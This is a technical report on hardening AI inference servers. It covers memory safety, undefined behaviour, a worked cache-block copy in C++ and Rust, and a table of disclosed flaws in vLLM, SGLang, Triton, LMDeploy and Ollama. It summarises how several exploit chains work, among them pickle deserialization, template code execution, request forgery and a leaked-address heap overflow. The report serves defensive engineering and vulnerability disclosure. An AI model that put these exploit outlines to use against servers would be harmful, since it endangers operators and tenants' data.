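# Memory-Safe Languages and Formal Verification for Hardening AI Serving Software

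## What is an AI serving stack built from, and what does hardening it mean?

An AI serving stack is all the software and firmware that a request to a hosted AI model passes through, from a web server at the top to a hypervisor at the bottom, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The stack handles the model's weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model) and customers' prompts and replies, all of which are worth stealing. Several customers, or tenants, often share the same machines, so a mistake in one layer can expose one tenant's data to another. Hardening the stack means changing the code or the hardware so that such mistakes do less harm, or proving that the code does not contain them.

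### The path of one request

vLLM is an open-source inference engine, a program that runs trained models and returns their output. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traced a request through its code as it stood in August 2025. A client sends a web message with a prompt and a few settings, such as the most tokens the model may generate. Uvicorn, a Python web server, receives the message and passes it to an application that uses FastAPI, a Python web framework. A tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each its integer ID. The front end picks the least busy engine and sends the request to it over a socket.

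The engine's scheduler queues the request and, before each pass through the model, selects which requests take part. It also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to reprocess earlier text. vLLM keeps this cache in GPU memory as a pool of blocks, often hundreds of thousands of them. Each block holds 16 tokens by default, so a request with 17 new tokens takes two. In each layer of the model, a block occupies 2 × 16 × *h* × *d* × *b* bytes, where *h* is the number of key/value heads, *d* is their size and *b* is the number of bytes per number. With eight heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers, that is 65,536 bytes. When a request ends, its blocks return to the pool with their contents intact so that a later prompt with the same opening can reuse them.

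The bare logic of all this is short. Neutree's *Understanding LLM Inference Engines* describes nano-vLLM, which reproduces the core ideas in about 1,200 lines of Python. The production engine has to support far more: Factory's *vLLM*, an automatically generated guide to the repository and so only a rough one, counts some 290 model implementations in the Python package, with a substantial C++ and CUDA library alongside. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, usually in an extended C++.)

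The request moves from the scheduler to a worker process, which copies the inputs to the GPU and runs the model through PyTorch. PyTorch is a tensor runtime, a library for arithmetic on large arrays, with a Python interface over a C++ core. The arithmetic happens in GPU kernels, functions that run in many threads at once. Few server operators write their own kernels. The vLLM documentation lists attention kernels from FlashAttention, FlashInfer, FlashMLA and Triton, among others, and matrix kernels from CUTLASS, so one server runs GPU code from many projects.

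To launch a GPU kernel, the runtime goes through the driver, which runs partly in the operating system's own kernel and partly in ordinary programs (user mode). Starting with its Blackwell generation, NVIDIA supports only the open-source version of the operating-system part. The CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver remain closed, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, could observe them only indirectly, by loading modified libraries in front of them. AMD's equivalent of the operating-system part passed six million lines of C code and headers in Linux 7.0, about 15% of the whole code base, according to Phoronix's *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code*. Linux 7.2 exceeds 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026), but any one server loads a small part of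 that because most drivers are for hardware it does not have.

Firmware runs below the driver. Recent Nvidia GPUs contain a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small RISC-V processor that takes over initialization and management tasks the driver used to perform on the CPU, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*. The firmware's size is public only in bytes, and Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* puts it at 62MB. The GSP communicates only with the operating-system part of the driver, but Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on that channel. The GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, which prevents substitution but doesn't protect against bugs in the signed version.

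The hypervisor controls which memory and GPUs each virtual machine can reach. It matters most where a cloud provider rents out virtual machines, because those customers constantly interact with the hypervisor directly, which customers who only call a model through a web interface never do.

| Layer | Usual language | Who can send it untrusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Web front end | Python | Any client of the service |
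| Tokenizer | Rust or C++ under Python | Any client, through the prompt |
| Scheduler and KV-cache manager | Python | Any client, through lengths, settings, timing and cancellations |
| Tensor runtime | C++ under Python | Whoever supplied the model file; clients, through array sizes |
| GPU kernels | CUDA C++, Triton | Clients, through token IDs and lengths that upper layers pass down |
| Driver | C and C++ | Any program on the machine with access to the GPU |
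| GPU firmware | Closed; presumably C, like the driver | The driver, and so anyone who has taken it over |
| Hypervisor | Mostly C | Every virtual machine on the host |

An attacker at the top of this table needs little access. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an ordinary client who has no privileges, sends only valid requests, and controls only their content, settings and timing. Such a client was able to corrupt other users' answers. Disclosed vulnerabilities are also concentrated in the upper layers. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) collected 529 vulnerabilities from 77 repositories and found 93% of them in the application and model-integration layers. However, the sample came from open-source projects around language models, so it could hardly include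 closed drivers and firmware.

### Memory safety and undefined behaviour

A program is memory-safe if it accesses only the memory it is entitled to. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Memory Safety* (2023), a report to the director of the US cybersecurity agency, divides memory safety into spatial and temporal safety. A program violates spatial safety when it reads or writes outside the bounds of an object, as in a buffer overflow. It typically violates temporal safety by using an object after freeing it. The report also classifies concurrent access to valid data without proper locking as a temporal safety violation. The standard example is a data race, in which two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, and nothing determines the order of the accesses.

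C++ treats all of these as undefined behaviour, which means the language standard sets no requirements for what the program does next. The program may crash, continue with corrupted data, or run instructions that an attacker has planted. The compiler may also assume that undefined behaviour never occurs, so it can delete a check that the programmer wrote to catch it.

The committee says memory-safety errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft and to Google's Chrome team, but warns that the share may differ among vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Python prevents such errors by default, but the committee notes that programmers commonly bypass this protection when they call C and C++ libraries for speed. PyTorch and vLLM get their speed by calling such libraries.

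### The cache-block copy

One small operation is enough to show what memory safety covers. In a cache-block copy the server copies *n* bytes of KV cache, on behalf of one tenant, to offset *i* of a buffer with capacity *c*. In C++ it might look like this:

```cpp
void copy_block(uint8_t* dst, uint32_t c,
                const uint8_t* src, uint32_t i, uint32_t n) {
    if (i + n > c) return;        // looks like a bounds check
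    memcpy(dst + i, src, n);
}
```

Suppose that `src` really does hold *n* bytes and that `dst` is still live. (If another part of the server has freed `dst`, the copy is a temporal error; if another thread is writing to the same bytes, it is a data race.) The copy is then right only on three conditions:

1. *i* + *n* does not exceed *c*.
2. The sum does not wrap round. A 32-bit machine number starts again from zero after 4,294,967,295, so *i* = 4,294,967,280 and *n* = 32 add up to 16. The check passes for any buffer of 16 bytes or more, and `memcpy` starts writing some four gigabytes beyond the start of the buffer.
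3. The block at offset *i* belongs to the tenant who made the request.

C++ allows unsigned numbers to wrap around, so the undefined behaviour is in the write that follows. A careful programmer would instead test `n > c || i > c - n`, which cannot wrap.

Memory safety covers both conditions on the sum. Because *c* fits in 32 bits, whenever *n* is above zero and the true sum is too large, at least one byte lands outside the buffer, whether or not the computed sum wraps. A memory-safe language or processor stops that write even if the arithmetic before it was wrong.

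Memory-safety checks do not cover which tenant owns a block, because neither C++ nor Rust has a built-in concept of a tenant. Tenants exist only in tables that the server keeps. vLLM allocates its cache once, at start-up, and hands out blocks from that pool, so the program may validly access every block. A copy into the wrong tenant's block therefore stays within bounds and writes to live memory. Returning a block to the pool does not deallocate its memory, so a request that reads a stale block also passes the temporal checks. The pool can weaken the spatial checks too. If *c* is the capacity of the whole pool rather than of a single block, a copy can run past the end of one block into the next without failing the bounds check.

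Zhao and colleagues found seven such failures, all cases of state corruption or broken isolation, in vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine. The developers confirmed all seven. In the case they studied most closely, a request picked up stale cache state and returned a fluent wrong answer, while the server neither crashed nor reported an error. Zhao and colleagues withhold the exact trigger, so it is unclear from the paper whether a memory error caused the failure, but a server can reuse the wrong cache block without one.

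### Four guarantees, in order

Engineers can promise more or less about a piece of code, and "secure" or "verified" may refer to any of four guarantees. Applied to the cache-block copy, from the weakest up:

1. No undefined behaviour. Whatever *i* and *n* are, the copy never writes outside the buffer or into freed memory. A program may achieve this by stopping: many memory-safe languages abort when an index is out of range.
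2. No run-time errors. The abort never happens either, because someone has proved that every call satisfies the bounds, or that the code turns bad requests away in an orderly manner. On a shared server this is a real gain, since an abort that one client provokes can end service for everyone in the same process.
3. Functional correctness. For every input the code does what its specification says. Here, bytes *i* to *i* + *n* − 1 of the buffer equal the source afterwards, and every other byte is unchanged. Ownership can enter at this level, but only if somebody writes it into the specification.
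4. Noninterference. One tenant's secrets cannot affect what another tenant observes, apart from permitted flows.

Functional correctness concerns single runs of the server, whereas noninterference compares two. For any two starting states *s* and *t* that differ only in tenant A's secrets, noninterference requires obs_B(*s*) = obs_B(*t*), where obs_B(*s*) is everything tenant B can observe once the server starts from *s*.

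Prefix caching, the reuse of cached prompt openings, shows why the comparison matters. If A and B send prompts with the same first page, the server can compute that page once and give both of them correct answers. But B's reply starts sooner when the page is already cached, so B can tell from the timing that someone else recently sent it. Gordic notes that vLLM lets operators add an extra value, called a salt, to the cache's lookup key so that only requests with the same salt share blocks. A proof of noninterference rules out the timing leak only if its definition of obs_B includes timing.

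Noninterference, the last step up, does not imply functional correctness, because a server could keep its tenants perfectly apart and still compute wrong answers. But both properties require the absence of undefined behaviour, because once a program triggers it, the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does next.

### The trusted computing base

Each guarantee also depends on things outside the code itself. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, including compilers and hardware. "Trusted" here means relied upon, wisely or not. A proof about the source code of the cache-block copy relies at least on the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the processor, and every other component that can write to the same memory.

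One way to shrink this base is to move code out of it. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) does this for small devices with a protected processor mode. It runs the inference library outside that mode and reports that the trusted code inside falls from 34,865 lines to 1,523. The line count stays the same when the developer changes the model or the library.

Proof shrinks the base differently, by replacing trust in a piece of code with trust in a shorter list of assumptions. *LARK* (2026), a system that uses the proof assistant Lean to check GPU kernels written by language models, attaches such a list to every result, made up of a fixed set of statements plus the kernel's signature and launch settings. The proof doesn't cover rounding, overflow or quantization (the use of low-precision numbers), which LARK checks with an ordinary test on a GPU.

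Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host can't read it. This removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base for secrecy and integrity, but everything inside the virtual machine remains part of that base. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. A buffer overflow in the inference engine is therefore as serious as it was without confidential computing.

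### The rival approaches

Five approaches to hardening compete for engineering money:

- Developers can rewrite components in a memory-safe language such as Rust, a course that CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends for this class of flaw.
- They can keep their C++ and harden it in place, with compiler settings, libraries that check bounds, and processors that tag memory.
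- They can run the code on CHERI hardware, which replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, pointers that carry bounds and permissions enforced by the processor.
- They can use graded proof, in which tools such as SPARK (for a subset of the language Ada) or Kani and Verus (for Rust) establish as many of the four guarantees as a component merits.
- They can aim for full proof, as the developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 and of Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine did, with machine-checked mathematics that ties a whole component to its specification.

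## Which attacks on inference servers would memory safety stop?

Memory safety would have stopped six of the fourteen flaws in the table below, and part of a seventh. In the rest, the server ran untrusted code or carried out a request it should have refused, without violating memory safety. All fourteen became public between 2024 and 2026 and affect open-source software: vLLM and SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Triton Inference Server, LMDeploy from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Ollama (a program for running models on one's own machines), and the Python binding of llama.cpp, a C++ engine that Ollama also uses. Most have a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

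The last three columns assume the defence covers the component that contains the flaw. "If specified" means a proof catches the flaw only if the specification forbids that behaviour.

| Component | Who can reach it | Root cause | Safe Rust | CHERI | Functional proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, messages between processes (CVE-2025-30165) | Anyone who can connect to the socket | Deserialization: pickle | No | No | If specified |
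| SGLang, code adapted from vLLM (no CVE) | Anyone who can connect to the socket | Deserialization: pickle | No | No | If specified |
| TensorRT-LLM, Python executor (CVE-2025-23254) | Anyone with local access to the server | Deserialization: pickle | No | No | If specified |
| llama.cpp's Python binding (CVE-2024-34359) | Whoever supplies the model file | Template run as code | No | No | If specified |
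| SGLang, reranking (CVE-2026-5760) | Whoever supplies the model file | Template run as code | No | No | If specified |
| LMDeploy, image loader (CVE-2026-33626) | Any client | Request forgery: fetches any address | No | No | If specified |
| LMDeploy, administrative commands (no CVE) | Any client, by default | Missing authentication | No | No | If specified |
| Triton, Python backend (CVE-2025-23319, -23320, -23334) | Any client | Mixed: leaked name, missing ownership check, then corrupted pointers | Last step only | Last step only | If specified |
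| Triton, HTTP handling (CVE-2025-23310, -23311) | Any client | Memory: stack array sized by the request | Yes | Yes | If it covers stack use |
| Triton, HTTP handling (CVE-2025-23328) | Any client | Memory: out-of-bounds write | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM, prompt embeddings (CVE-2025-62164) | Any client | Memory: unchecked positions in an array | Yes, in PyTorch | Yes | Yes, in PyTorch |
| vLLM, video decoding (CVE-2026-22778) | Any client of a video model | Memory: heap overflow, helped by a leaked address | Yes, in FFmpeg | Yes | Yes, in FFmpeg |
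| Ollama, model conversion (CVE-2026-7482) | Any client, by default | Memory: out-of-bounds read | Yes, as would safe Go | Yes, if Go's allocator set bounds | Yes |
| Ollama before 0.7.0, model loader | Any client who can load a model | Memory: unchecked index | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Memory errors account for six rows (43%), unsafe deserialization for three (21%) and template execution for two (14%). Request forgery, missing authentication and the mixed Triton chain have one row each (7%).

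### Pickle, and how copied code spread it

In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, a company that sells run-time protection, found that Meta's Llama Stack used Python's pickle module to unpack messages from other processes. The messages arrived over ZeroMQ, a messaging library, through sockets that required no authentication. Unpacking bytes into objects is called deserialization. It is dangerous with pickle because a pickled object is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call functions by name. The sender chooses the functions, so a server that unpacks a malicious message runs the sender's code.

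A pickle attack works in a memory-safe language because it doesn't violate memory safety. Python's interpreter checks every list index and frees an object only when nothing refers to it any more, even while it runs the attacker's function. Memory safety limits where a program may read and write, but not which functions it may call. Python is unusually permissive about calls because it can look up almost any function by name while the program runs. This also makes pickle convenient, since a developer can send any object to another process without describing its format first.

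A rewrite in Rust would probably get rid of pickle, because Rust's usual serialization libraries fill in types that the programmer declared beforehand. But the benefit would come from the change of format, and Meta got it in Python by switching to JSON, which can only describe data. Modular, whose Max Server had the same flaw, switched to msgpack, another data format. Nvidia instead added an HMAC to TensorRT-LLM, a keyed checksum which shows that the sender knew a secret. This limits who can send a pickle but not what the pickle can do. According to the security vendor Corgea, deserialization flaws later turned up elsewhere in TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-33255 and CVE-2026-24142), and one of the fixes replaced pickle.

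Oligo found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. There is strong evidence that SGLang and Max Server copied the code, since SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM" and Max Server borrowed from both. Oligo shows only that TensorRT-LLM's code is similar, and two teams can easily pick the same convenient function independently. Copied code also stayed vulnerable after vLLM dealt with its version in May 2025 by making a newer engine the default. SGLang's fixes were still incomplete when Oligo published its account, and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable.

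It is harder to say how exposed these sockets are. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers, though these sockets do not necessarily pass data to pickle. Nvidia's official record for TensorRT-LLM, as reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), lists local access to the server as a requirement for the attack.

### Code inside model files

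A model file often contains a chat template, a small program that formats a conversation as a single prompt. Most are written in the template language Jinja2. In Jinja2's ordinary environment, template expressions can call Python's own functions, so Jinja2 also provides a sandboxed environment that prevents this. SGLang's reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by relevance to a query, used the ordinary environment. If an operator downloaded and served a malicious model, any request to that endpoint therefore ran code written by the model's author.

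CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, recommended the sandbox but had received no reply from the maintainers when it published its note in April 2026. The cloud-security company Wiz later listed only versions before 0.5.11 as affected (*CVE-2026-5760*), which suggests that a fix followed. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) puts CVE-2024-34359 in the same class. That flaw is in the Python package around llama.cpp, so rewriting the C++ engine in a memory-safe language would not have removed it.

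Like pickle, the template flaw would probably disappear in a pure Rust server, which has no Python functions for a template to call. CHERI would make no difference, because the interpreter is working as designed. A functional proof could help, but someone would have to specify that a template may produce only text, and a developer who thought of that requirement would most likely have used the sandbox already.

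### Requests the server should have refused

LMDeploy serves models that accept images, and a client can supply an image as a web address for the server to fetch. Before version 0.12.3, the server fetched any address, including internal ones that outsiders cannot reach. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, lets an attacker make requests from the server's position in the network. Cloud machines can obtain credentials from an internal address, and Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) notes that the credentials of GPU machines often give access to stores of model files and training data. Memory safety would not stop this attack, because the fetch never accesses memory out of bounds. The developers fixed the flaw by adding a function that checks the address before the server fetches it.

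Sysdig also ran a decoy server, which someone attacked 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main advisory database. The attacker may have had longer than that, because the project had posted its own notice three and a half days before the attack. Memory safety would not have prevented this attack. By contrast, CISA's analysts had recorded no exploitation of Triton's CVE-2025-23311 when they reviewed it in August 2025, according to its GCVE entry.

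The same attacker tried an LMDeploy administrative command that disconnects one engine in a cluster from another. In the affected versions, these commands required no authentication by default. Missing authentication has only one row in the table, but it lets more people reach many of the other flaws. Ollama starts without authentication and listens on every network interface. Triton makes authentication optional on most routes and leaves it off by default, and a default vLLM installation has none. Turning on authentication doesn't fix the faulty code, but it limits how many people can exploit it. This helps a company's internal server more than a public service, where an attacker can sign up.

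### True memory corruption

vLLM's CVE-2025-62164 comes closest to the cache-block copy. A client can send prompt embeddings, vectors that stand in for the text of a prompt, as a saved PyTorch array. If the array is sparse, it stores only the non-zero entries and the position of each one. To expand it, PyTorch allocates the full array and writes every entry at its position. Since version 2.8.0 PyTorch has by default skipped the check that the positions are valid, and vLLM did not switch it back on, as the project explains in its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-MRW7-HF4F-83PF* (2025). It is the cache-block copy without its first line: the client supplies the offset *i*, and nothing compares it with the capacity *c*.

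vLLM's developers had loaded the array in PyTorch's restricted mode, which blocks the usual pickle attack. They had guarded against hostile instructions and left the hostile numbers unchecked. The project's severity score assumes an attacker with a low level of privileges, whereas Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* calls the path unauthenticated. Both can be right, depending on whether the operator has set an API key.

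The invalid write happens in PyTorch's C++, so a Rust version of vLLM that still called PyTorch would inherit the flaw. The video flaw, CVE-2026-22778, involves a library that vLLM uses indirectly. vLLM decodes video with OpenCV, which bundles FFmpeg 5.1.x, and OX Security found a heap overflow in FFmpeg's JPEG2000 image decoder. An attacker exploiting an overflow normally has to guess where things are in memory, because operating systems randomize the layout. But vLLM passed on an error message from a Python image library that contained a memory address. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* says this cut the guessing from four billion possibilities to about eight. Python exposed the address without violating memory safety, since an address is just a number until unsafe code uses it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) says the flaw affects only servers with a video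 model.

Ollama's developers wrote most of it in Go, a memory-safe language, but it has had two memory flaws. Sonar found the earlier one in the C++ part. A model file lists the numbers of certain layers, and the loader used each number as an index into a C++ vector without checking its range, so a hostile file could change memory beyond the vector. The later flaw, CVE-2026-7482, is in the Go code. When Ollama converts a model to another number format, it relies on the size the file declares. If the file declares more data than it contains, Ollama reads past the end of the buffer and copies whatever is there, including other users' prompts and secret keys, into the new model. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* reports that the commands for creating a model and uploading it elsewhere require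 no authentication by default.

Go would ordinarily have stopped the program at the first invalid read, but the developers had used Go's `unsafe` package, which turns that protection off. Cyera reports that the flaw is in the one place where Ollama uses the package. Rust also lets developers bypass its memory protections, so the "yes" in the safe Rust column applies only to code that doesn't do this.

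The two oldest-looking bugs are in Triton. Its HTTP code put an array on the stack, the limited region where functions keep their local variables, and sized it by the number of pieces the request occupied in memory. A client can influence that number, and with enough pieces the array outgrows the stack. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) reports that at least one of the bugs entered the code more than five years earlier. Safe Rust doesn't allow a stack array's size to be set while the program runs, so the programmer would have had to use the heap, the pool for data of varying size. Nvidia's C++ fix uses the heap and returns an error if the allocation fails. Another out-of-bounds write in the same request handling, listed in Snyk's *Out-of-bounds Write Affecting triton-inference-server/server package* (2025), became public six weeks later.

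For several of these flaws, preventing the invalid memory access would still leave an outage. Safe Rust responds to an out-of-range index with a panic, which a server can often confine to one request. A CHERI processor raises a trap, which by default ends the whole process. An outage is far better than stolen weights, but some of these attacks were only shown to cause an outage in the first place. The Trail of Bits researcher crashed Triton but didn't manage to run code on it, and the same request would presumably still have stopped the server on CHERI hardware.

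### A leak and a missing check in Triton

Triton runs each model through a backend. Its Python backend has a C++ core that exchanges data with a separate Python process through a shared memory region with a private name. Clients on the same machine can also register their own shared regions to avoid sending large arrays over the network. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes two mistakes. An error message could include the private region's name, and the registration command did not check whether a client owned the region it named.

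The chain of flaws that Wiz describes lets a remote client read and write the backend's private memory through ordinary commands. Each access is within bounds and goes to live memory. It violates only the ownership condition on the cache-block copy, which neither Rust nor CHERI checks. Memory safety becomes relevant at the next step, when an attacker can overwrite pointers in the private region to steer the backend outside it. CHERI would refuse a pointer built from ordinary bytes. Safe Rust would check an index before using it, although mapping shared memory requires some unsafe Rust. By then the attacker can already read and alter data in transit. Wiz says the chain can lead to full control of the server but has withheld details of the last step, so outsiders can't check how much depends on the pointers.

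### What the count is worth

The fourteen flaws were chosen to cover each class, not sampled at random, so a few different choices would change the 43%. The figure also depends on whether flaws are counted by root cause or by CVE number. The table happens to contain fourteen CVE numbers too, three of them from the Triton chain. TechRadar's *Security flaws in key Nvidia enterprise tool could have let hackers run* lists two of those three as out-of-bounds errors, although Wiz's account starts with a leak and a missing check. Counting CVE numbers and accepting TechRadar's labels gives eight memory errors out of fourteen, or 57%.

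Labels can also cause an undercount of memory-safety flaws. NVD classifies vLLM's video flaw only as a leak of sensitive information, so a count by NVD category would miss the heap overflow. GitLab lists both categories. One flaw can also have two CVE numbers. CERT/CC describes what appears to be the same Ollama bug under CVE-2026-5757 and attributes it to an unchecked use of Go's `unsafe.Slice`.

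Published flaws also reflect where researchers have looked. Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition, added a category for AI software in 2025 (Gerste, *Lethal Language Models*, slides, 2025). Trail of Bits chose Triton partly because it was a target there, and found the stack bugs with the help of a tool that searches for a known dangerous C function. Such tools find memory errors more easily than missing ownership checks, because memory errors have recognizable patterns. Triton's August 2025 release finished fixing 17 numbered flaws listed by BeyondMachines, enough for one product to dominate a small count.

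Other flaws reach the catalogues late or never. In Oligo's account, SGLang's pickle flaw had no CVE number of its own. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates Ollama's fix for CVE-2026-7482 to 25 February 2026, ten weeks before Cyera disclosed the flaw. The large AI companies' proprietary servers are missing from the catalogues because outsiders cannot inspect their code.

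The often-quoted 70% figure describes products from Microsoft and Google's Chrome team, not inference servers. Those products include very large, long-lived C and C++ codebases. Sorting the table by the language of the faulty code gives a fairer comparison. Six of the flaws are in C or C++ (counting vLLM's embedding flaw under PyTorch, where the write happens). Five of those are memory errors, and the sixth is the Triton chain. Seven flaws are in Python, and none of them is a memory error. The last is in Go code where the developers had switched the checks off.

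Six cases are too few for five out of six to count as evidence against 70% or for any other precise figure. The split by language is more informative than the total. The 70% figure is a reasonable guide to the C++ parts of an inference server but a poor one to the whole server, because clients can reach so much Python code. For the Python parts, the effective fixes were a data-only message format, a template sandbox, an address check and authentication, all of which take much less work than a rewrite. Memory-safe languages and CHERI would help most in the native libraries that Python calls, where a team has to protect PyTorch and FFmpeg as well as its own code.

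## What does rewriting in Rust guarantee, and what has it delivered?

Rust provides the first of the four guarantees, the absence of undefined behaviour, without anyone writing a proof. A program in safe Rust can't write outside a buffer, use memory after freeing it or contain a data race, as long as the compiler and any unsafe code it relies on are correct. By November 2025 Google had found only one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust in Android. Inference servers would benefit less, because most of their native code is in C++ and CUDA libraries that a Rust server would probably call rather than replace.

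### The cache-block copy in Rust

Every value in Rust has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Passing a buffer to another function normally transfers ownership to that function, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old name. So a program can't free the same buffer twice, and a function can't keep using a buffer after giving up ownership.

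Code that needs a value only for a while borrows it through a reference. At any moment, a value can have either any number of read-only references or one writable reference, but not both. This rule also prevents data races, because no thread can write to a value while another has access to it. Threads that must share changing data have to use a lock or a similar mechanism. Each reference has a lifetime, the part of the program where it is valid, and the compiler rejects any reference that could outlive the value it points to. These checks happen at compile time and add no run-time overhead.

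Here is the copy from the first section, translated as literally as possible:

```rust
fn copy_block(dst: &mut [u8], src: &[u8], i: u32, n: u32) {
    let end = i + n;                     // can still wrap round
    dst[i as usize..end as usize]
        .copy_from_slice(&src[..n as usize]);
}
```

The capacity *c* is gone because `dst` is now a slice, a reference that carries its own length. The `&mut` gives the function exclusive access to the buffer while it runs, so safe Rust code that passes a freed buffer, or one that another thread is writing to, won't compile.

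Rust checks the bounds at run time because the compiler can't know *i* and *n*, which arrive with the request. The range must not start after it ends, it must end within `dst`, and `src` must hold at least *n* bytes. If any of these conditions fails, the program panics, which means it either unwinds, cleaning up as it goes, or aborts.

The wrapping sum that defeated the C++ check does not corrupt memory in the Rust program. With *i* = 4,294,967,280 and *n* = 32, a debug build panics at the addition. A release build, by default, lets the sum wrap to 16, as C++ does. The range then starts at 4,294,967,280 and ends at 16, so Rust panics before it copies anything. Every wrapped sum causes a panic, because the computed end, *i* + *n* − 2³², is below *i* whenever *n* is below 2³². To refuse the request instead of panicking, a programmer can use `checked_add` for the sum and `get_mut` for the range.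 Both return `None` on failure, which the server can turn into an error message for one client.

The programmer must still ensure that each cache block belongs to the right tenant, but Rust's types can help. The cache manager can hand out each block as a handle that only the manager can create and nobody can copy. Returning the block to the pool uses up the handle, and the compiler rejects any later attempt to read the block through it. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* lists catching certain logic errors at compile time as one reason to write a driver in Rust. Using plain integers as block numbers is simpler, but then the compiler can't catch reads of returned blocks. Even with handles, the manager's table could list the wrong tenant for a block.

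### What the run-time checks leave, and what they cost

A recent flaw in tokenizers, Hugging Face's Rust library, closely resembles the one in the cache-block copy. When the library loads a tokenizer file, it makes a scratch buffer as long as the longest entry in the vocabulary. It then writes merged tokens into that buffer, but a hostile file can contain one that doesn't fit. VulnCheck's *tokenizers BpeBuilder Buffer Overflow via merge token* explains that Rust turns the overrun into a panic that aborts the process. Whoever supplies the model files can therefore crash the server as it loads them. OSV's *CVE-2026-85670* (2026) lists a publication date of 4 September 2026 and a severity of 7.1 out of 10, which is high for a crash.

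VulnCheck also describes a subtraction in the same place whose result can go below zero, and warns of possible memory corruption in release builds. In safe Rust, the wrapped result can't corrupt memory by itself, because the next bounds check would catch it. Corruption would require unsafe code that uses the result, and VulnCheck doesn't identify any. Its severity score reflects only a loss of availability.

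Other errors get through the compiler too. Trail of Bits' *Rust-proof your code with our new Testing Handbook chapter* (2026) describes unwind safety, nondeterminism and arithmetic errors as underappreciated. Unwind safety matters particularly for servers, because a server that catches a panic to keep serving other clients may continue with data that the failed request only half updated. If that data is the table of cache blocks, the recovery could mix up tenants' data.

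Bounds checks can slow a program because each adds a comparison and a branch, though the compiler removes a check when it can show that the index is always in range. The cache-block copy needs only a few comparisons per block, which is 65,536 bytes per layer in the earlier example, so the slowdown should be negligible. Loops that index one element at a time slow down more, because the check repeats for every element and can keep the compiler from generating code that processes several at once.

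Google's Android figures don't show how much the checks slow programs overall, because they measure developers' work rather than program speed. The only speed figure in Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) is for Chromium's QR code generator, which became 20 times faster after moving to Rust let its developers remove the sandbox around it. This is little evidence about the speed of bounds checks, but it illustrates why a fair comparison is between Rust and C++ plus whatever defences the C++ needs.

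### Unsafe Rust and the libraries underneath

Some work is impossible in safe Rust, such as controlling a device through its memory addresses or calling a function written in C. For this, the programmer marks a block with the keyword `unsafe`, which permits a few extra operations, mainly following raw pointers and calling functions that the compiler can't check. Rust's other rules still apply inside the block. Good practice is to wrap the block in a function that safe code can't misuse, so that reviewers can concentrate on that function.

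*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of Android's Rust is inside unsafe blocks. Reviewers have to read more code than that, because an unsafe copy often uses a length computed by nearby safe code, and a mistake in that length can make the copy write out of bounds.

Android's near miss involved a similar faulty check. CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes AVIF images, contained a buffer overflow in unsafe code (CVE-2025-48530). OSV's *ASB-A-419563680* (2025) attributes the flaw to an incorrect bounds check and says an attacker could have combined it with other bugs to run code remotely without any action by the user. The Hacker News reports its severity as 8.1. The flaw reached only a pre-release branch of Android 16, and Google fixed it in August 2025.

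Even on a released phone, the overflow would have been hard to exploit. Android's hardened memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large allocations with guard pages, which no code is allowed to access, and the program crashed when the overflow reached one. Vander Stoep therefore calls the flaw non-exploitable under Scudo, but adds that it wasn't clear from the crash reports that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Scudo protects C++ code just as well, so Android's protection in this case didn't depend on Rust.

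A flaw in a virtual machine monitor, part of the hypervisor layer, matters more to cloud providers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found one in a production monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw was in an unsafe operation, and it let a malicious virtual machine write out of bounds in the host process's memory. An attacker could easily have used it to cause an outage on the host, but the model didn't manage to build a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues note that a monitor can't avoid unsafe operations altogether, because hardware uses raw memory addresses.

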